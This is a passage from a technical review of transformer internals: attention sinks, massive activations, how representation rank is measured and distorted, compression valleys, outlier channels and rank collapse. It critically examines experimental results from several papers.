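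*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that the token in the first position never receives information from any other token. This gives the position one natural advantage as a sink. In models whose tokens attend only to a sliding window of recent text, Gu and colleagues found sinks at the first token of the text, but typically not at the first token of each later window. The first token of a later window has already attended to earlier tokens, so its hidden state varies with the text.

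Diffusion language models produce text by repeatedly revising a whole passage, and their tokens can attend in both directions, so no position has the first token's special status. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), these models still have sinks, but the sinks move between revision steps and often fall on mask tokens or white space. The sink is consistently the token with the smallest norm, as expected if it serves to keep the head's output small.

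### Sinks as a learned bias

If a head attends to the first token only because its weight has to go somewhere, it should stop doing so when given a better place to put that weight. Gu and colleagues tested this by adding an extra learned key to each head, which belonged to no token but which every token could attend to. They also varied the value vector paired with that key.

| Addition to each head | Heads with a sink on the addition | Heads with a sink on the first token | Validation loss |
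|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Learned key and learned value | 72.8% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 73.3% | 0% | 3.72 |
| Learned key, value fixed at length 20 | 1.5% | 25.9% | 3.71 |
| Learned value only, always added | – | 17.5% | 3.73 |

The third row is good evidence for the do-nothing explanation, because the extra key became the sink even though its value was exactly zero. When the extra key's value was large and fixed, the sink returned to the first token, whose value could be kept small. Models with the learned key and a zero or learned value had no massive activations, so massive activations seem to have served mainly to create a sink.

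Gu and colleagues also replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 without making the weights add up to one. The sink rate fell from 18.2% to 0.4%, and the loss improved slightly, from 3.73 to 3.70. When they divided the sigmoid weights by their sum, sinks returned in 30% of heads. The requirement that weights add up to one is therefore a cause of sinks, at least at this size. In models with a billion parameters, the sigmoid again nearly eliminated sinks (2.5% against 45.1% with softmax), but the loss was slightly higher, at 3.10 against 3.07. The sink rates for unnormalised sigmoid attention were measured on weights rescaled after training, because the raw weights are not shares of a total.

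A sink may also supply a constant that the model uses. Sun, Chen and colleagues split each head's output into the part from spike tokens and the part from all other tokens. The part from spike tokens was essentially the same for every attending token, so it acts like a bias term. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes a later study that found the same consistency in every head with a sink. The constant's strength can still vary between tokens. A token that gives the sink a weight of 0.3 receives a third as much of the constant as a token that gives the sink a weight of 0.9.

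### A brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks prevent tokens from becoming too similar through repeated averaging over many layers or a long text. A head that attends to the first token leaves the other tokens mostly unmixed.

They make the argument precise by asking how much a small change to token i's initial vector can affect token j's vector after L layers. Their bound is

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j}\; \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \bar a^{(\ell)}$$

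where C is the largest factor by which any layer can stretch a change. A path is a chain of tokens through which the change can travel from i to j, with one step per layer. Each step contributes ā, the attention weight summed over heads, plus a term for the residual connection when the change stays at the same token. If ordinary tokens give each other weights of 0.3, a path with two moves between tokens contributes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If a sink reduces those weights to 0.03, the contribution is 0.0009. The sink itself can't pass the change on, because nothing that happens at later tokens affects the first one.

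This is only an upper limit, and it treats the attention weights as fixed even though changing a token would alter them. Barbero and colleagues tested what happens in practice by changing single words in prompts for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the other tokens when they removed the start-of-text token. But removing this token can damage a model in other ways. In one of their own small models, trained with the token always in first place, removing it lowered the sink rate from 91% to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The change may therefore have spread further in Gemma partly because the model had stopped working properly.

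The theory also predicts more sinks in larger models, and the Llama 3.1 family fits.

| Model | Heads | Sink rate (threshold 0.8) | Heads without a strong sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1,024 | 46.0% | about 550 |
| 70B | 5,120 | 73.5% | about 1,360 |
| 405B | 16,128 | 78.3% | about 3,500 |

However, the number of heads without a strong sink also rises. Larger models may have more specialised heads, each irrelevant to most texts, and the do-nothing explanation would then predict the same trend. The two explanations are hard to separate because a head that does nothing also doesn't mix tokens.

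*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* extends the theory to spikes. It argues that sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between those tokens and the sink. This agrees with the geometry above, because normalisation nearly erases a spike token's other channels, so a head that attends to it receives a constant instead of the token's own content.

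### A bias towards nearby text

Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby words. They observed that heads with sinks attend mainly to tokens close to the query. A large weight on the first token leaves little for distant text, so the head can behave almost as if it had a short window.

They tested this in the series of 7-billion-parameter training runs described earlier. The standard run used 100 billion tokens, but the appendix lists 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, which is only 10 billion, so one of these figures is presumably a misprint. Their sink ratio counts a head if any token in the first half of a 64-token text has a score above 0.3. In the runs below, they varied which positions counted towards the training loss.

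| Positions in the loss | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1% | 5,411 | 12.4 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 46.3% | 4,442 | 10.6 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 7,193 | 10.6 |

Sinks became much rarer when the model never had to predict a token with little text before it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that training on short contexts produces sinks. But they measured sinks on 64-token texts, and the last two models received no training signal for their predictions at those positions, so these models may still have sinks further into a text. The same runs are clearer evidence that a huge spike is not enough to produce a sink, since the model with the largest activation in the table had sinks in only 13% of its heads.

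The first three rows also conflict with a result from Barbero and colleagues. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens and found essentially no sinks with a context of 128 tokens and many more with longer contexts. In the 7B models, however, a context of 256 tokens produced nearly as many sinks as one of 4,096. The amount of training may explain the difference. In the small models, sinks developed more slowly with shorter contexts, so the short-context models might have caught up with more training.

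### Retraining without spikes

Spikes form because the residual stream accumulates large values, and they help create sinks because RMSNorm divides by the size of the whole vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues changed both conditions. "Sandwich" normalisation adds a second RMSNorm to each block's output, which limits how much the block can write into the stream. In another version, they normalised the block's input only for the queries and keys. They also tried DynamicTanh, which squashes each channel separately instead of normalising the vector, so a spike in one channel can't shrink the others.

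| Normalisation | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Sandwich | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Sandwich, queries and keys only | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |

The largest activation fell by 86% to 98%, while the sinks remained and perplexity did not get worse. With DynamicTanh, the first token still served as the sink, but through a different mechanism, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues did not trace. They report one value per design, so the small differences between sink ratios may be due to chance, but the drop in the largest activation is far too large to be explained that way.

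Changing the feed-forward block did not remove the sinks either. With plain GELU blocks, the sink ratio was 69.3%. When attention layers replaced all the feed-forward blocks, the ratio was 73.9% and the largest activation was only 637.

The size of each head mattered much more. With 32 heads per layer, the sink ratio rose steadily from 4.1% at 8 dimensions per head to 27.9% at 32 and 46.0% at 128. Larger heads also give the model more capacity overall, so Sun, Canziani and colleagues repeated the test with the total number of dimensions across heads fixed. The ratio still rose, from 11.0% with 512 heads of 8 dimensions to 52.1% with 16 heads of 256.

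An attention sink needs a key that is close to many queries but far from the ordinary keys, which should be harder to achieve in a head with few dimensions. The cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.35 in 8 dimensions and 0.09 in 128. In a small head, a query that points towards the sink key is therefore more likely to match ordinary keys as well.

### Retraining without sinks

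An output gate gives a head another way to do nothing, because a gate value near zero switches the head off regardless of where it attends. Sun, Canziani and colleagues followed earlier work by Qiu and colleagues and varied the information the gate depends on.

| Gate | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Current hidden state, one gate per channel | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
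| Current hidden state, one gate per head | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| Current hidden state, one gate for all heads | 31.2% | 316 | 10.2 |
| Token's position, not its hidden state | 41.1% | 1,755 | 10.1 |
| Fixed after training, one gate per head | 41.3% | 1,884 | 10.1 |

Sinks nearly disappeared when the gate could switch individual heads on and off according to the current hidden state. A fixed gate can't do this, because a head such as Gemma's apostrophe head has to be active at some tokens and inactive at others. Nor can a single gate shared by all heads, because some heads may be needed at a token where others aren't. These results strongly support the view that a sink works as an improvised gate.

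They are also compatible with the mixing theory, because a closed gate stops mixing just as a sink does. But they count against Barbero and colleagues' stronger suggestion that sinks may be necessary for training capable models on long contexts. Average perplexity is a limited test of this, since it could hide worse performance on tasks that depend on distant details.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues suggest that the sink ratio indicates how well training has gone. In their standard design, doubling the training data raised the ratio from 46.0% to 63.3% while perplexity improved. The gated models show that this can't hold across designs, and it doesn't always hold within a single design either. When Gu and colleagues increased weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5, the sink rate rose from 18% to 41%, but the loss worsened from 3.73 to 3.80.

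### Why deleting a spike can still remove the sinks

The retrained models have sinks without large spikes, but removing the spike from an already trained model can eliminate its sinks. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, 2025) prevented the spike from forming in LLaMA3 8B by removing one feed-forward output at the first token. The share of heads with a sink at that token fell from 85–100% in most layers to zero.

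The two experiments test different claims, since spikes can be necessary for sinks in a particular trained model without being necessary for transformers in general. LLaMA3 8B learned its key and query matrices with the spike present, and its heads identify the first token by the nearly constant vector that the spike produces after normalisation. Removing the spike changes this vector and therefore the token's key, which the existing queries no longer match. A model trained without large spikes can learn different weights that identify the token in another way.

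Even trained models differ in this respect. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues mention cases where sinks persisted after the intervention. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* reports that removing the sink token's value vector can restore sinks after the spikes are gone. This suggests that losing the constant key is not always the only reason sinks disappear. Without the spike, the first token's value vector may also no longer be small, so a head attending to it would no longer output almost nothing.

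A trained model may tolerate, or even benefit from, a milder change. Shi and colleagues weakened the sinks without removing them by masking, before attention, some of the channels that RMSNorm amplifies most. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, this raised average accuracy on five test sets from 64.4% to 64.9% without further training. The small gain suggests that the sinks in this model were stronger than they needed to be.

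### Secondary sinks

Some models also develop sinks halfway through the network, at tokens anywhere in the text. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for these sinks in long chains of reasoning about mathematics problems. They counted a token as a sink if its hidden state had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to that of the first token in the same layer.

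In DeepSeek-14B, for example, the tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 looked ordinary until layer 22. The feed-forward block there turned their hidden states towards the first token's direction and made them far larger, while their keys and values became small. This resembles how the first token's spike forms, but in a much later layer. The preparation starts before layer 22, as the future sinks had already formed a separate cluster from other uninformative tokens by layer 19.

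Secondary sinks last between 2 and 22 layers and attract less attention than the first token. Those with larger feed-forward outputs last longer and attract more attention. Secondary sinks appear where the first token's sink score is lowest, so Wong and colleagues suggest that they compensate for its decline. This evidence is correlational, and removing the secondary sinks would be a better test.

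Wong and colleagues found them in DeepSeek-14B and several generations of Qwen models, but not in Llama 3.1, Phi-4 or CodeLlama. They were absent or weak in small base models and became more prominent after further training on mathematics, as a comparison of Qwen2 with Qwen2-Math shows. Their effect on the quality of a model's answers is still unknown.

Common sink metrics can miss sinks that form after the first token, and some measure only the first token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues divide a token's total attention by the full length of the text, not by the number of tokens that can attend to it. In a text of 10,000 tokens, a sink at position 9,530 could then score at most about 0.05, even if every later token directed all its attention there. Wong and colleagues use a score that avoids this problem by dividing by the number of tokens that can attend to the sink, but for a sink near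 the end, the score averages over very few tokens.

### Models with built-in alternatives

Developers have begun to build alternatives to sinks into their models. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) lists several, including output gates, modified softmax functions and gates on the value vectors. It notes that it is still unclear how output gates suppress sinks, although the retraining results make it plausible that the gate takes over the sink's function.

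OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models add a learned number b to each head's softmax:

$$a_{tj} = \frac{e^{s_{tj}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{k \le t} e^{s_{tk}}}$$

The weights on real tokens no longer have to add up to one. If b is 0 and four tokens all score −10, they receive a total weight of about 0.0002, whereas ordinary softmax would give each a weight of 0.25. The head can therefore output almost nothing without attending to a sink token.

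Even so, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found massive activations and sinks at the first token of GPT-OSS, particularly in the middle layers. The sinks were weaker in alternate layers, perhaps because those layers restrict attention to nearby tokens and often can't reach the start of the text. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that the model still needs the first token to supply a constant, because b has no value vector of its own. But in the small models of Gu and colleagues, an extra key with a value of zero was enough to remove the sinks. The results may differ because the score of an extra key depends on the query, whereas b is the same for every token, much like the fixed gates that failed to remove sinks in the 7B models. Nobody has yet tested this explanation.

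## How is the rank of a representation measured, and what distorts it?

Massive activations also distort measurements of a whole layer, as a single value of 1,000 did in the earlier example with two tokens and two channels. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of singular values, which researchers summarise in several ways. Two common summaries can differ by a factor of more than 100 on the same hidden states.

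### Five measures

Let Z be a representation matrix with N rows (tokens), d columns (channels) and singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, in descending order. The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the squares of all the entries. Dividing σ₁² by this total gives the share of the matrix that lies along its leading direction, and the stable rank is the reciprocal of that share:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

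If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the stable rank is k.

The participation ratio and the covariance effective rank describe how the rows vary around their average. To compute them, subtract the average row from every row (this step is called centring) and find the singular values of the result. Their squares, divided by N − 1, are the eigenvalues λ of the covariance matrix. Then

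$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

$$\text{covariance effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j q_j \ln q_j\Big), \qquad q_j = \frac{\lambda_j}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

RankMe, which Garrido and colleagues proposed in 2023 for models that learn from unlabelled images, is also the exponential of an entropy. It uses the singular values without squaring them, and it doesn't centre the matrix:

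$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Big), \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_k \sigma_k}$$

The original definition also adds a tiny constant to each p. Wang (2026) points out in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* that diagnostic code often uses the covariance effective rank in place of RankMe, with no mention of the change.

Ignoring centring, a matrix with singular values 3 and 1 has squared values of 9 and 1, or shares of 90% and 10%. These give a stable rank of 1.11, a participation ratio of 1.22 and an effective rank of 1.38. RankMe uses the unsquared values, whose shares are 75% and 25%, and comes to 1.75. For any matrix, each measure in this order is at least as large as the one before. Stable rank depends only on the largest share, while RankMe gives small singular values the most weight.

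The fifth measure, mean cosine similarity, compares the directions of all pairs of rows:

$$\bar c = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} \frac{z_i \cdot z_j}{\lVert z_i \rVert\,\lVert z_j \rVert}$$

The mean cosine similarity between tokens measures how much their hidden states point in a common direction, not their rank. If 50 tokens have the hidden state v and 50 have −v, the mean cosine is −0.01, which makes the tokens look perfectly spread out even though the matrix has rank one.

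Papers use "anisotropy" for two kinds of measure. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, use it for average cosine similarity, following Ethayarajh. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use it for the largest squared singular value divided by the sum of all squared singular values, which is one divided by the stable rank.

### A long row and a shared offset

Suppose a layer holds 100 tokens whose hidden states are at right angles to one another and have length 10. One more token, at right angles to all of them, has length 1,000. The singular values are then simply the lengths of the rows. The long row's square is 1,000,000 and the other 100 squares add up to 10,000, so the long row has a share of 99.0% and each other row about 0.0099%. The effective rank of the squared singular values is

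$$\exp\big(0.990 \times 0.00995 + 0.0099 \times 9.22\big) \approx 1.11$$

The row lengths add up to 2,000. The long row makes up 50% of that total and each other row makes up 0.5%, so RankMe is exp(½ ln 2 + ½ ln 200) = √400 = 20. Scaling every row to the same length makes all 101 singular values equal, so every rank measure becomes 101.

A second matrix is low-rank for a different reason. Each of its 100 tokens has its own component of length 10, orthogonal to those of the other tokens. All the tokens also share a component of length 50 in one further direction, similar to the effect of a large and nearly constant outlier dimension. The table shows both matrices under different treatments. For uncentred matrices, the participation ratio and effective rank use squared singular values instead of eigenvalues.

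| Matrix | Treatment | Stable rank | Participation ratio | Effective rank | RankMe | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long row | None | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 20 | 0 |
| One long row | Centred | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 19.8 | 0.47 |
| One long row | Rows normalised | 101 | 101 | 101 | 101 | 0 |
| Shared offset | None | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.40 | 40 | 0.96 |
| Shared offset | Centred | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | −0.01 |
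| Shared offset | Rows normalised | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.40 | 40 | 0.96 |

Normalising the rows removes the effect of the long row but not the offset, because the rows with the offset already have equal lengths. Centring removes the offset but not the effect of the long row, and it can add a distortion because the long row pulls the average towards itself. Subtracting that average gives every ordinary token the same component of −9.9 in that direction, and tokens that were at right angles now have a mean cosine of 0.47. Normalising the rows before centring, as Wang does, is therefore safer.

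The untreated matrix with the long row is anisotropic in only one of the two senses. Its leading share is 99%, close to the maximum, but its mean cosine is zero.

When the matrix has a long row, the measures based on squares barely reflect the other tokens. If all 100 ordinary tokens in the first matrix collapsed onto a single direction, the effective rank would fall only from 1.11 to 1.06, whereas RankMe would fall from 20 to 1.4.

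There is a good argument for normalising rows in a transformer, since each block reads a normalised copy of the residual stream, from which the lengths have been removed. But the lengths still matter, because the longer a token's hidden state is, the less a later block can change its direction by adding to it.

### The number and choice of tokens

A matrix with one row per token can't have a rank above the number of tokens, so too few tokens make any representation look low-rank. If N tokens are drawn at random from a distribution with equal variance in all d directions, their participation ratio is about Nd/(N + d). With 1,024 channels, that is 91 for 100 tokens, 506 for 1,000 and 991 for 31,000, although the true value is 1,024. RankMe should need even more tokens to settle, because it gives so much weight to small singular values. The number of tokens doesn't limit mean cosine, and adding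 more only makes the average less noisy.

Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, tested how the number of texts affects the participation ratio and covariance effective rank. They computed both for eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and divided each value by its maximum, the smaller of N and d. With 10 texts, the models' order by participation ratio was nearly unrelated to their order with 1,000 texts (a rank correlation of 0.05). With 100 texts, the correlation with the 1,000-text order was at least 0.98 for both measures. The values still changed beyond 100 texts. For Qwen-14B, the normalised participation ratio fell from 0.007 to 0.004.

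Participation ratios also varied with the kind of text, by up to a factor of three between sets of instructions and encyclopedia articles. The order of the models changed less, particularly for effective rank. Effective rank generally rose with the length of the text. These numbers are therefore comparable only if the texts, their number and their length are the same.

### One large row forces a dominant direction

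The matrix with the long row is a special case of a theorem that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues published in October 2025. Let x₀ be the hidden state of the first token, M its squared length, and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the other rows. Let θᵢ be the angle between x₀ and row i, and let α be the average of cos²θᵢ over the other rows, weighted by their squared lengths. Then

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

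The bound follows because σ₁² is the largest sum of squared projections that the rows can have onto any single direction, so it is at least the sum along the direction of x₀. In that sum, the first token contributes its whole squared length M, and each other row contributes ‖xᵢ‖²cos²θᵢ. The other rows' contributions add up to αR.

All the squared singular values together add up to M + R. Writing c for M/R, the leading share therefore satisfies

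$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2} \ge p, \qquad p = \frac{c + \alpha}{c + 1}$$

If the leading direction has at least a share p, the entropy H of the squared singular values is highest when the rest is spread evenly over the remaining directions. For a matrix of rank r, and p of at least 1/r, this gives

$$H \le -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p) + (1-p)\ln(r-1)$$

In the example, c = 100 and α = 0, so both bounds are exact. They give p = 0.990 and H = 0.101, which is the logarithm of the 1.11 above.

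The theorem holds for any matrix, and its only condition on how the other rows are arranged concerns their average alignment with x₀. It also means that text length alone can change the result. Suppose the first token's hidden state has 100 times the norm of each of the others and is at right angles to them. The leading share is then at least 99% in a text of 100 tokens, 91% in one of 1,024 and 71% in one of 4,096. The layer looks less collapsed in the longer text only because there are more ordinary tokens alongside the same large one.

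In real models, the large row belongs to the token with the massive activations. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues checked the bounds in Pythia 410M, averaging over 100 texts. The bounds were loose in the early layers but nearly matched the measured values in the middle layers, even without the alignment term. The first token's squared length was almost the same as both σ₁² and the sum of the squared lengths of all the rows.

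### Deleting the large row's source

The theorem shows that a large row must produce low entropy, but a real layer could have low entropy for other reasons. To test whether the large row was the cause, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted the feed-forward output at the first token in the first layer of LLaMA3 8B, the same intervention that eliminated the sinks.

| | Intact model | After the deletion |
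|---|---|---|
| Lowest entropy in the middle layers | 0.02 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| First token's length relative to the others | about 100 times | at most 2 times |

(A figure caption gives the normal length as about 1,000 times that of the other tokens.)

In Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M, the massive activation builds up in several stages. Deleting one stage only partly restored the entropy, but deleting all of them removed the compression. In Pythia 410M, capping the largest values at lower levels generally gave higher entropy.

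The drop to 0.02 came from the first token, but how much spread the deletion restored is unclear. The paper gives these entropies in bits, but its plots label them as normalised, which usually means a fraction of the maximum. If 0.5 is in bits, the effective rank after the deletion is only 2^0.5, or 1.4, and the layer remains very compressed. If it is a fraction of the maximum, a text of 200 tokens has an effective rank of about √200, or 14.

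The deletion also changed the other tokens' hidden states, because without sinks the heads mix information between those tokens differently. A cleaner check would leave the network unchanged and drop the first token's row from the matrix before computing the entropy. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues don't report this check.

### What is left of the compression valley?

The low entropy of middle layers is called the compression valley. The entropy of the squared singular values falls sharply after the early layers and recovers towards the end. Skean and colleagues described this pattern in 2025, before the theorem, and explained it as an information bottleneck in which the model discards irrelevant detail.

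Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured entropy, attention sinks and the norm of the first token's representation at every layer of six models, using 7,500 school mathematics problems. From one layer to the next, changes in this norm had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy. In the Pythia models they followed through training, large first-token norms, attention sinks and the valley in entropy appeared together by about step 1,000 of 143,000.

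Gemma 7B has an entropy valley even though its first token's hidden state starts out very long and does not grow. Instead, the hidden states of the other tokens get shorter in the early layers and longer again near the end. This is good evidence that relative length determines the valley. In the other models too, part of the recovery comes from ordinary tokens getting longer, starting around the middle of the network. The ratio of the first token's length to theirs falls from over 1,000 to below 10, and the entropy rises whether or not the tokens' directions have become more varied.

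Chakraborty and colleagues found the same bottleneck in all eight of their models. In the middle layers, both of their measures were at their minimum, so essentially all the variance lay along one direction. They interpret this as the network distilling its input into a compact form. But a few very large rows should also produce this result, even after centring. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that measures at their minimum can't show differences between the models.

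Wang's October 2026 audit is the best available evidence on what remains after normalising the rows. It used about 31,000 tokens from 256 texts and an unmodified Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers and 1,024 channels.

| Layer | Rows | Covariance effective rank | RankMe | Leading share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Raw | 1.06 | 120 | 99.5% |
| 14 | Normalised | 309 | 718 | 5.8% |
| Last | Raw | 193 | 771 | 13.4% |
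| Last | Normalised | 192 | 765 | 13.1% |

On the raw hidden states, the effective rank of a healthy model's middle layer (layer 14) is almost exactly 1, so it has no room to fall if something goes wrong. After normalisation it is 309, well above the last layer's 192, so by this measure layer 14 isn't compressed compared with the output. Its RankMe is still about 6% lower than the last layer's. RankMe does keep a usable range on raw states, as Wang stresses, but the large rows still lower it by a factor of six.

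The raw figures for layer 14 give some indication of the hidden spread. If one direction has 99.5% of the variance and the overall effective rank is 1.06, the other 0.5% must have an effective rank of about 210. Rounding makes this estimate very rough, but the true value can't be lower than about 34.

Wang attributes the dominant direction to massive activations without showing which tokens produce it. The numbers are plausible if the 256 first tokens do. Their activation vectors would have to be about 150 times as long as those of ordinary tokens to account for 99.5% of the variance.

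The last layer hardly changes because Wang takes its hidden states after the model's final RMSNorm, which has already made the rows similar in length. If these are compared with raw hidden states from the middle layers, the rank will appear to recover at the end even if the tokens' directions are no more varied there.

The evidence so far suggests that the valley in raw entropy comes mostly from a few rows with large norms. However, Wang's result covers only one layer of one small model, so it may not hold in other layers or models, and Wang did not set out to test compression valleys. It is also still unknown whether the ordinary tokens become somewhat compressed, because raw entropy can't show this.

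### Are compressed layers more useful?

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues think the compression is useful, and their main evidence comes from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the hidden states of one layer while the network is frozen. The researchers trained probes on four sets of multiple-choice questions and on a set of sentences with positive or negative sentiment. They also ran 32 tests of how well hidden states summarize a text. The best layers were consistently 25–75% of the way through the network, and did 10–20% better than early or late ones. Next-word predictions, in contrast, kept improving up to the last layer.

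Low-rank representations can plausibly be good for classification. If the representations of all positive sentences lie near a vector v and those of all negative sentences lie near −v, one direction is enough to separate them perfectly. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) cites work arguing that a perfectly even spread of representations can conflict with such clusters, and work in which preserving or increasing anisotropy during training improved results.

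However, the direction that dominates the valley can't help a probe tell one text from another if every text begins with the same start-of-text token, because that token's hidden state is then identical for every text. A probe that uses only the last token excludes this state, and a probe that averages over all tokens includes nearly the same contribution from it each time. The probes must therefore get their information from the other tokens, and the entropy of the raw matrix is a poor measure of how compressed those are.

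The match in depth is also weak evidence. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues place the compressed phase between 20% and 85% of the network's depth, so a peak at a random depth would fall inside it about two times out of three. Other changes with depth could also produce a peak in the middle without compression. Early layers have had little chance to combine information from different words, and late layers specialise in predicting the next word.

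The deletion experiment could provide a more direct test. If compression makes the middle layers useful, probes should do worse after the deletion restores the entropy. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report no probe results for the altered models. A drop in accuracy would still be ambiguous, because the deletion also removes the sinks. The researchers suggest that massive activations help by limiting the mixing between tokens, which could be true even if the low entropy does nothing.

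Chakraborty and colleagues have some separate evidence, from the last layer, that models with more compact representations perform better. Among their eight models, those with a lower participation ratio and effective rank were better at continuing sequences of symbols such as DYDYDY (correlations of −0.79 and −0.71). The association remained after adjusting for model size. However, they designed this task themselves, and on an independent test with brackets the association with effective rank was weaker and not statistically significant. Results from eight models in three families cannot show whether compactness improves performance or is only associated with something else that does.

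### Outlier channels and cosine similarity

A few columns can distort a measure as badly as a few rows. Cosine similarity is a sum over channels, so each channel's contribution is easy to separate:

$$\cos(u, v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between u = (10, 1, 0) and v = (10, 0, 1) is 100/101, or about 0.99, but it drops to zero if the first channel is removed.

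In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel measured these contributions in four transformers with 768 channels, using 500,000 random pairs of tokens from encyclopedia articles. They removed the channel that contributed most and checked how much of the variation in the original similarities the remaining channels explained. The table also includes Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.

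| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Contribution of the largest channel | Variation explained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 4.6% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 56.6% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12.4% |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 99.8% |

In BERT and XLNet, a single channel largely determines which tokens count as similar. GPT-2's largest channel mainly raises all similarities by about the same amount, so it has little effect on which pairs are most similar. But after removing three channels from GPT-2, Timkey and van Schijndel could explain only 23.2% of the variation in similarity.

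These channels matter much less to the models' predictions than to cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed each channel in the last four layers, one at a time, and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved. The channels that dominated cosine similarity did not dominate these changes in probability, although the mismatch was milder in BERT's final layer. Outlier channels can still affect predictions, as Macocco and colleagues lowered pythia-12b's accuracy by zeroing its outlier channels together.

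Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising each channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. With standardised channels, cosine similarities agreed better with people's judgements of which words are similar, and the apparent decline in the quality of later layers disappeared. Standardising is less suitable for measuring rank. Wang avoids it because it gives every channel the same variance, and a rank measure should detect differences in variance between channels.

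Outlier channels mattered much less in a 2026 test of rank measures by Chakraborty and colleagues. In the last layer of their eight models, the channel with the highest variance accounted for 9% of the total variance on average, and the top five together for 19%. When they clipped the values in those five channels to within three standard deviations of the mean and recomputed both measures, the order of the models did not change.

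This is consistent with the 2021 result, because a covariance-based measure subtracts each channel's mean, so a large constant value that would dominate cosine similarity has no effect on it. The two results also come from different models, and 9% of the variance is too little to dominate a rank measure.

Clipping has a fairly mild effect, however. A channel with high variance but no extreme values passes through almost unchanged. Extreme values also raise the standard deviation that sets the limit. If 1% of tokens have a value of 1,000 in some channel and the rest have zero, the limit is about 308, so the clipped values are still very large. The test therefore supports comparisons between last layers, where no channel was very dominant before clipping, but it doesn't make the middle-layer measurements reliable, because nearly all the variance there lies along one direction.

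## Why does attention lose rank with depth, and do trained transformers suffer from it?

Much of the low rank measured in middle layers comes from a few very long token vectors, while the vectors of ordinary tokens still point in many directions. Attention can also cause a more complete collapse, in which the ordinary tokens' vectors become alike.

Attention loses rank with depth because it averages across tokens. Suppose three tokens have the single numbers 0, 4 and 8 as hidden states, and each token gives itself a weight of 1/2 and each of the others 1/4. One round of attention turns the states into 3, 4 and 5, and a second turns them into 3.75, 4 and 4.25. The gap between the largest and the smallest falls from 8 to 2 to 0.5. No attention weights could widen it, because an average always lies between the smallest and largest values that go into it.

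### The 2021 theorem

Dong and colleagues measure the distance from complete collapse with the residual, which is what remains of a representation matrix X after subtracting the closest matrix with identical rows:

$$\mathrm{res}(X) = X - \mathbf{1}x^\top, \qquad x = \arg\min_{x}\lVert X - \mathbf{1}x^\top\rVert$$

For the tokens 3, 4 and 5, the closest identical rows are 4, 4 and 4, and the residual is −1, 0 and 1. (It has nothing to do with residual connections, which are also called skip connections.)

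Let r₀ be the size of the residual at the input and r_L its size after L attention layers with H heads each. The theorem is

$$r_L \le c^{(3^L-1)/2}\; r_0^{\,3^L}, \qquad c = \frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}}$$

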